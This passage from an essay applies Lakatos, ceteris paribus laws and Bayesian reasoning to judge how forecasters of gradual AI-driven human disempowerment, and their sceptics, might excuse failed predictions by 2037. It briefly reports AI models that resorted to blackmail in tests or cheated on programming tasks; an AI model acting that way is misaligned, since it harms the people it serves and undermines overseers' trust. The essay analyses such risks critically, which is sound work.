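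Lakatos therefore proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single hypotheses. A programme has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up. The hard core of Newton's programme is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, and supporters adjust these when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian checks the assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light and, if necessary, proposes that there is an undiscovered planet. Lakatos considered such adjustments normal. He thought every programme always has unsolved problems and facts that contradict it.

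A programme that adjusts its belt is progressive if it also predicts new facts that people had not imagined or that rival theories ruled out, and observers confirm some of them. Edmond Halley, working with Newton's theory, calculated from a short stretch of a comet's path when it would come back, and it returned in 1758, after his death. In a degenerating programme, supporters adjust the belt only to catch up with facts that other people have already found. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society. When it took place in Russia, they explained afterwards why it had happened there.

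By this standard, Neptune was a progressive change and Vulcan was not, although Le Verrier defended the same hard core both times.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that Lakatos wanted a criterion that would exclude Soviet Marxism from science. Since he wanted this result from the start, getting it is only weak evidence for the criterion. The criterion's success with Newton's theory is somewhat better evidence.

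A more serious difficulty is that Lakatos set no time limit. A programme that has degenerated for decades may still recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a deadline rules nothing out. Lakatos's distinction works best in retrospect, when the whole series of adjustments is visible, and is much less help to someone deciding whether to accept an excuse they are hearing for the first time.

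### "Other things being equal"

Economists often include an exception in the law itself. For example, when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, its price will rise, other things being equal. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* law, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Earman and Roberts (1999) see little hope of listing everything that could interfere with such a law, so the clause stays vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, many philosophers have argued that such laws have no testable content. If "other things being equal" only means "unless it doesn't happen", the law is true whatever happens to prices.

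Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that, roughly, a *ceteris paribus* law has content if each exception to it can be explained by an independent factor, meaning one that also explains something other than that exception.

Suppose demand for bread rises but its price does not. One economist blames a government price limit. The limit also explains the queues outside bakeries and the illegal sales at higher prices, so this explanation passes Pietroski and Rey's test. A second economist blames a hidden reluctance among bakers to charge more. This explanation fails if the only evidence for the reluctance is the unchanged price. The test requires anyone who uses a ceteris paribus clause to say what interfered, which others can then check, but not to list every possible interference beforehand.

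However, this test is too easy to pass. Gerhard Schurz proved in 2001 that it accepts almost any pair of events as a law, provided that the second event has identifiable causes of its own. For example, green scarves have nothing to do with colds, but the law that people who wear them catch colds, other things being equal, passes the test because there is always an independent reason why some wearers stay healthy. Some are immune to the virus, which a blood test could show and which also explains why they stayed healthy when the rest of their family fell ill.

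The scarf law passes because the test covers only the exceptions, not whether scarves make any difference when nothing interferes. A good explanation of a failure therefore lets us keep a theory but provides no evidence for it. Someone who defends the law of demand also needs cases in which demand rose, nothing interfered, and prices went up more than they would have otherwise.

Schurz also noted that the test assumes determinism, meaning that every exception has a sufficient cause. If some exceptions are partly due to chance, they have no such cause, and a good law could fail the test.

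### Dividing the blame

The tests so far either accept an excuse or reject it. Bayes' rule instead divides the blame between the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis according to how probable each was before the failure. In *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), Michael Strevens argues that the standard way of doing this begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution, and proposes another. Gershman, a psychologist, uses Strevens's formula to explain why people's beliefs survive so many failures. With T for the theory and A for the auxiliary hypothesis, it is

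P(T given the failure) = P(T) × (1 − P(A given T)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A given T)).

Suppose doctors test a drug that should lower blood pressure. The theory is that the drug works, and the auxiliary hypothesis is that the patients took their pills. Before the trial, the doctors are 90 percent sure of the theory and, independently, 60 percent sure of the auxiliary hypothesis. Blood pressure does not fall.

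In 100 such trials, we would expect 54 where the drug works and the patients take it, 36 where it works but they don't take it, 6 where they take it but it doesn't work, and 4 where neither is true. The failure rules out the 54. The drug works in 36 of the remaining 46, so the doctors should now be 78 percent sure that it works. They should be only 13 percent sure that the patients took it, so the trial probably failed because they didn't.

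The table gives the results for other starting points.

| Drug works (before) | Patients took the pills (before) | Drug works (after) | Patients took the pills (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 78% | 13% |
| 90% | 95% | 31% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% | 29% | 43% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 90% |

A failed prediction always makes the theory less probable, but how much less depends heavily on how probable the auxiliary hypothesis was. Doctors who were almost certain that the patients took the pills have to give up most of their confidence in the drug, even if they began 90 percent sure that it worked.

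Gershman concludes that keeping a theory after a failed prediction can be rational. But his Bayesian calculation depends on the probabilities people start with, and a theory's supporters can start at 99 percent without violating Bayes' rule. People also seem to prefer hidden causes to chance, which makes it easy for them to explain away failed predictions. Gershman cites an experiment by Laura Schulz and Jessica Sommerville in which four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time and inferred that something was blocking it.

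Gershman calls a hypothesis ad hoc when it was improbable beforehand but, if true, would make the prediction's failure very likely. The proposals that the planets Neptune and Vulcan existed both fit this definition. Bayes' rule applies to ad hoc hypotheses as it does to any others, so a good one differs from a bad one only in how improbable it was beforehand and how well it accounts for the evidence.

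Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied to Strevens in 2005 that his solution depends on a simplification much stronger than it looks. Strevens assumes that the failed prediction changes the theory's probability only by ruling out that the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis are both true. This holds only if the failure is as probable when the theory is true and the auxiliary hypothesis is false as it is when the theory is false. In the example, a trial in which patients don't take an effective drug would have to be as likely to show no effect as a trial of an ineffective drug.

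That assumption may well be wrong. Patients who neglect their pills usually still take some of them. Suppose this is enough to lower blood pressure in half of the 36 trials. Then only 18 of those trials fail, along with the 10 in which the drug doesn't work, so the doctors should be 18/28, or 64 percent, sure that the drug works, instead of 78 percent. Cases that break the assumption may be fairly common, because a false auxiliary hypothesis often explains only part of a failure, though Gershman, citing Strevens, describes such cases as probably rare.

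In the same example, repeating the excuse after each failed trial makes it less likely that the drug works. Under Strevens's assumption, each failure multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.4, the chance that the patients did not take it. If three more trials fail and the doctors blame a new group of patients each time, the probability that the drug works falls from 78 percent to 59, then 37, then 19. The excuse was reasonable the first time and is just as plausible for each trial taken alone, but it is unlikely to explain all four failures.

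The doctors could avoid most of this argument by testing the patients' blood. If the patients did take the pills, only the 6 trials with a useless drug remain, and the theory is refuted. If they did not, the failure is almost no evidence about the drug, and the probability that it works returns to 90 percent. Testing the auxiliary hypothesis directly makes the starting probabilities matter much less.

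### Five tests

An explanation for a failed prediction is probably an excuse if it fails most of the following tests. It does not have to pass all of them. The hypothesis that Neptune existed failed the first and turned out to be true.

- **The proponent stated it before the failure.** Nobody can then have designed it to fit the result, and critics had a chance to check it beforehand.
- **It has independent support.** Evidence other than the failure shows that it is true, as queues outside bakeries do for a limit on the price of bread.
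- **It yields new predictions.** Le Verrier's calculation gave astronomers a position in the sky as well as an explanation for the orbit of Uranus.
- **Observation could show that it is false.** A blood test could show that the patients took their pills. No test could rule out a reluctance among bakers that reveals itself only in an unchanged price.
- **The proponent does not keep extending it.** One neglected course of pills is a plausible explanation for one failed trial. After four failed trials, the proponent needs evidence that the patients neglected the pills every time.

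## Testing the explanations that could excuse a failed prediction

Suppose it is 2037, the past decade brought no visible signs of gradual disempowerment, and someone who predicted it has to explain why. AI may not be capable enough yet, or employers may be slow to adopt it. Prosperity may be hiding the loss of influence, the prediction may have used the wrong milestone, or society may have reacted in time. Any of these could be true. To judge whether an explanation is an excuse, critics need to know when the person first offered it and what supports it besides the lack of visible disempowerment.

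### AI is not capable enough yet

The explanation that AI was not yet capable enough is the easiest to defend, because proponents of the threshold reading included that condition from the start. Raymond Douglas's claim begins "if AI gets capable enough", so it predicts nothing for years in which AI falls short. Someone who holds the incremental reading can't use this explanation as freely, since on that reading even limited AI takes away some human influence once employers use it.

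The claim that AI is still too weak should be supported by a test result below the milestone that the proponent named. A proponent who instead infers it from steady wages is using the failed prediction as evidence for the excuse, as the economist did by inferring the bakers' reluctance from the unchanged price of bread.

Many proponents have not named a capability milestone. Kulveit and colleagues say that the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes "critically compromised" still need research, so nobody could use their paper in 2037 to check whether AI had passed them. The explanation that AI has not yet reached the milestone holds while the milestone is fixed and AI measurably falls short of it. It becomes ad hoc when the proponent raises the milestone, or counts AI as capable only if it has had the predicted effects.

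If a prediction's milestone is a badly chosen test, people may be tempted to excuse a failed prediction by saying that AI is "not really capable", even after AI has passed the test. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the *AI 2027* forecasters and two of their best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best humans on all the benchmarks leading companies were reporting in 2025. They also agreed that it would not be very surprising if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Anyone who uses one of those benchmarks as the milestone should therefore know that AI could pass it and still lack basic practical skills. If AI passes it and the predicted disempowerment does not follow, the prediction has failed, even if the objection that AI is "not really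 capable" is correct.

When a prediction fails, proponents may also be wrong to suspect its claims about AI first. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo forecast what AI would be like by 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record, as told by critics, is weak evidence. But if it is typical, a failed prediction of disempowerment is more likely to be wrong about institutions than about AI.

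### Adoption is slow

Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David noted that the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Many factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory around the work. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

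Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a technology with many uses must first retrain staff and redesign their work. Official statistics count the cost but miss much of what this work creates, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. For example, if 10 of a firm's 100 employees spend two years on redesign, its measured output per worker drops by about a tenth while it builds something of lasting value. After allowing for such investment in computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. The J-curve could explain a missing rise in productivity, but it doesn't explain why a loss of political influence would fail to show.

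In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor apply this history to AI. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They argue that companies must turn a model into a product, people must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must change. Each stage limits how fast AI can take effect, and better models do not remove the limits at the later stages. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In slides of the same title, Narayanan estimates that AI's transformative effects will take "decades".

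How fast people are adopting AI depends on what counts as adoption. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people are taking up AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that access is different from use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024.

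*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey, reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms employed 32 percent of workers, and 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer functions. In Fortune that July, Lichtenberg (2026) still called workplace adoption "kind of begrudging". However, in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas thought revised data were beginning to show signs of AI in national productivity figures, where he had at first found none.

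So "adoption is slow" has good independent support as an explanation in 2026, but it will remain credible in 2037 only if its proponents specify a maximum lag. The surveyed firms expected the share using AI to reach 22 percent within six months, and at that pace half of all firms would use it by about the end of 2029. Using AI for one function is far from replacing people, so a proponent would do better to set a threshold for the share of working hours or tasks done by AI. Once AI has passed that threshold, the proponent can't claim that "real" adoption has yet to begin.

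Someone who cites electricity to explain a delay should also accept its forty-year timetable. For a milestone reached in 2030, that would mean effects by 2070, which is a legitimate prediction if the proponent makes it now. If a proponent predicted effects within ten years and cites electricity only after that deadline has passed, the comparison is a reason to make a new prediction, but the old one still counts as a failure.

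Excusing a failed prediction by pointing to slow adoption would also weaken the theory, which relies on competition to make companies and states replace people. If AI became cheaper and better than people at most work, and employers still hardly used it ten years later, competitive pressure would be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues claim. Replacement could still lead to disempowerment, but there would be less reason to expect replacement.

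### Prosperity hides the loss

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that relative disempowerment would probably come with strong growth, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". For example, if output doubled while labour's share fell from 55 to 45 percent, total pay would still rise by 64 percent, and few workers would feel that they had lost anything. A proponent who says in 2037 that growth hid the shift would therefore be giving an explanation published before the result was known.

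The paper describes similar effects outside the economy. A government that had automated its work might reduce crime and petty corruption and improve services while its citizens lost the ability to influence it. The cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, since artists have modern tools and can reach a wider public, but marginal in the countries around them. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud cites English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. His understanding is that they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

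After a quiet decade, prosperity could explain why people felt content or protested no more than before, but it could do little to excuse the failure of the theory's economic predictions. The decade counts as quiet partly because labour's share of income stayed on its trend, and growth can't hide a fall in that share.

The explanation that prosperity is hiding a loss of power is stronger for politics, because contented citizens seldom test their power. A government that would give in to their demands may behave the same as one that would not, as long as they demand nothing. The proponent therefore needs an indicator of how conflicts turn out, which could be whether governments still adopt policies that most voters want and AI companies oppose, or whether strikes against automation still win concessions. If prosperity were hiding a loss, people should lose more of these conflicts than they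 used to.

If people win as often as before, and the proponent replies that the real loss is harder to see, the explanation has become ad hoc. Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment may cause harms that people cannot "even recognize in advance". This is a fair reason for caution, but a proponent could use it to explain away any lack of evidence.

### That was not the real milestone

People have often revised what an achievement in AI would mean after a machine got close to it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, he concluded that playing chess did not require thought. This revision came after the fact, but it was right, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, which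 anyone could check.

A forecaster can also have good reason to drop a milestone. A proponent who had chosen parity with experts on GDPval could point out that when models reached parity, AI agents were still failing most projects in the Remote Labor Index. This is evidence about the test itself, and it would be equally strong if labour's share of income had collapsed. But if the proponent's only objection to the milestone is that the predicted outcome didn't follow, that objection just restates the failure.

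Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, and in 2040 people live comfortably and still have a say in government. Duvenaud could reply that the frightening phase was always going to come later, when land or energy ran short. That would not be moving the milestone, because Duvenaud had already described this scarcity stage in an interview published in January 2026. The reply also yields a new prediction that land or energy will become less affordable for people as the machine economy grows.

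But it would not rescue the claim that governments will neglect people once they no longer need them, because ten years of responsive government after AGI would be evidence against that claim. A proponent could make the scarcity stage testable by naming the size of economy at which it would begin, such as a hundred times today's, and checking each time the economy doubled whether an ordinary income bought less land and energy than before. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

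Someone else might predict a loss of influence within ten years of AGI, see none, and only then adopt Duvenaud's later stage. That person should record the first prediction as a failure before making the second. A proponent who revises the prediction this way three or four times may still turn out to be right, but has a poor record of predicting when the effects will begin.

### Society reacted and prevented it

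Some predictions fail because people believe them and act to prevent what they predict. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and the worst of the damage never came. Few people think this refutes the chemists, because scientists saw the amount of CFCs in the air level off and then decline.

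Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios do not account for such reactions. In his reading, Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback only where it makes the danger worse and treats the public almost as onlookers, although people who feel a technology threatens their freedom or livelihood have often organised against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI.

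Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI itself. This could happen before AI reaches any technical threshold, so a prediction could be self-defeating even if its milestone is far away.

Proponents have given this possibility some attention. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI advisers loyal to their users might help people see what was happening and coordinate against it, and that it was "not at all clear" whether this or the pressure towards disempowerment would win. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic about protest, because a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it early. They also expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. A proponent who attributes the quiet decade to a successful reaction therefore has to give up that expectation, even if the rest of the theory holds.

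A proponent of the explanation would have to show that the reaction came first, that it was large enough, and that people kept more of their influence where it happened. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ, which would allow comparisons. If people kept their influence equally well in countries that did nothing, the reaction can't be the reason. On a smaller scale, researchers could compare screenwriters whose contracts restrict AI with similar writers who have no such protection. The explanation becomes ad hoc when the only evidence that the reaction worked is that the predicted disempowerment didn't happen.

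By this standard, reaction explains little of what has happened so far. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The critique also fits many futures, which is the weakness Jedlička finds in its targets. A revolt might stop AI, fail, or strengthen the existing order, and disempowerment might proceed for years before unrest suddenly interrupts it. Jedlička leaves to later research the conditions under which each mechanism would decide the outcome.

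### How the five together can excuse any outcome

A proponent who keeps all five explanations in reserve has one for every way in which the decade could be quiet.

| What people find in 2037 | Explanation available |
|---|---|
| AI has not reached the milestone | AI is not capable enough yet |
| AI reached it, but employers hardly use AI | Adoption is slow |
| Employers use AI widely, and people are richer and content | Prosperity hides the loss |
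| People still win their conflicts with governments and companies | That was not the real milestone |
| People kept their influence after a new tax on AI | Society prevented it |

If people did lose influence, the proponent would claim success. No result would then count against the theory, even though each explanation is reasonable by itself.

Critics can begin by checking whether the explanations are consistent with each other. If employers have hardly used AI, it has probably not created the wealth that is supposed to hide the loss. If the milestone was the wrong one, proponents can no longer excuse the prediction by saying that AI has not reached it. They may need different explanations for different countries, but two contradictory explanations can't both account for the same result.

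Even explanations that are consistent with each other weaken the theory's prediction when combined. Suppose that each of the five has an independent 20 percent chance of being true, whether or not the theory is, and that any one of them would keep the decade quiet. If the theory is true, the chance of a quiet decade is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A proponent who accepts these estimates in 2027 should say that they expect to see nothing by 2037.

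Suppose also that the theory starts with a probability of 30 percent, and that a quiet decade has a probability of 95 percent if the theory is false. The table shows how probable the theory should be after a quiet decade if investigators have shown some of the explanations to be false.

| Explanations still possible | Probability of the theory after a quiet decade |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 4 | 21% |
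| 3 | 18% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 0 | 0% |

Ruling out the first two explanations lowers the probability by five points, while ruling out the last two lowers it by fourteen. A critic who proves that AI reached the milestone therefore lowers the probability less than it might seem if the other four explanations remain open. The proponent can make this work unnecessary by deciding in 2027 which explanations to allow and what evidence each would need.

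### The charge of unfalsifiability

Critics have accused other warnings about AI of being compatible with any outcome. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI trained by present methods will develop alien goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, the company its three writers founded.

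Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence, and call one that does not "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not demand proof from a superintelligence, since none exists yet. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison everyone. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would make language models behave well, and afterwards said their theory had been compatible with this all along.

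In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, such as models that resorted to blackmail in tests or cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues find these behaviours human rather than alien, so they think the examples favour the opposite theory.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied to the essay that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical. The commenter said there may be good reasons to expect a dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, and that critics dismiss laboratory demonstrations of it as artificial. Another commenter thought the danger did not depend on alien goals, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous.

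The first reply is right that a claim about future conditions can be meaningful before those conditions arrive. Engineers can know what will happen to a bridge under a load it has never carried because they have tested steel under smaller loads. Likewise, a logical argument that relies on premises about how training shapes an AI's goals needs evidence for those premises.

The essay's charge is not aimed at gradual disempowerment and fits it less well. The theory doesn't depend on hidden motives, since Kulveit and colleagues allow for AI systems that do exactly what their designers intend. Researchers can study the consequences of one of its main premises, that states treat people better when they need them, in countries that exist today. The incremental reading predicts effects from weak AI, and even the threshold reading predicts early signs such as rising pay for the remaining human tasks.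 But the complaint about reinterpretation would apply if proponents said in 2037 that their theory had never implied anything about the previous ten years.

### The same tests for sceptics

Sceptics can protect their view in much the same way. Whatever AI learns to do, they can say it is still ordinary automation and that people will move on to other work, as they did after earlier inventions. They can blame the business cycle if labour's share of income falls, and cite the hand-loom weavers as a precedent if a profession disappears.

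Some of what Narayanan and Kapoor say sounds hard to refute. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis strikes many readers as "almost tautological", and that its core is a causal framework, whatever the specific effects of AI turn out to be. In their view, a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to the thesis, nor should a breakthrough make anyone more doubtful of it. They decline the *AI 2027* forecasters' request to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only within the other side's view. One of Narayanan's slides predicts that for labour, "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

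They have nevertheless made several predictions that could prove their view wrong. The guide predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the joint statement that Asterisk published, they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if "strong AGI" is in use within ten years, which the statement defines as AI that can do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and more cheaply. Few proponents of gradual disempowerment have named a comparable result that would count against their own view by a set date.

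These commitments still leave ways to excuse a failed prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system is an AGI depends on its surroundings as well as on the system, so a success in the laboratory might not count. They have also argued that people may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether someone has built AGI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself. This exception is legitimate if people can recognise the discontinuity without looking at its effects on jobs. Otherwise, any abnormal effect on jobs could be treated as evidence of a discontinuity, and the prediction could never fail.

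*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a research organisation to collect evidence on AI's self-improvement, its spread and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. This evidence would help to test whether proponents of gradual disempowerment can still blame slow adoption for a failed prediction.

Sceptics should also be careful about claiming quiet years as a success. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reported the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Thompson thought this was what one would expect from a normal technology. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel 2026) similarly finds that people are taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But someone who holds the threshold reading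 would expect the same before the milestone, and complementarity even predicts the rising pay. If such figures count against any reading, they count against the incremental one.

A sceptic who wants a fair test could also make a capability-indexed prediction, such as that once AI completes 90 percent of the Remote Labor Index for less than freelancers charge, labour's share of US output will stay within three percentage points of its trend for the next eight years. If the share fell ten points below trend and the sceptic replied that the AI was never advanced enough to count as a break with ordinary automation, the sceptic would be moving the milestone, just as a proponent would be by making the same excuse.
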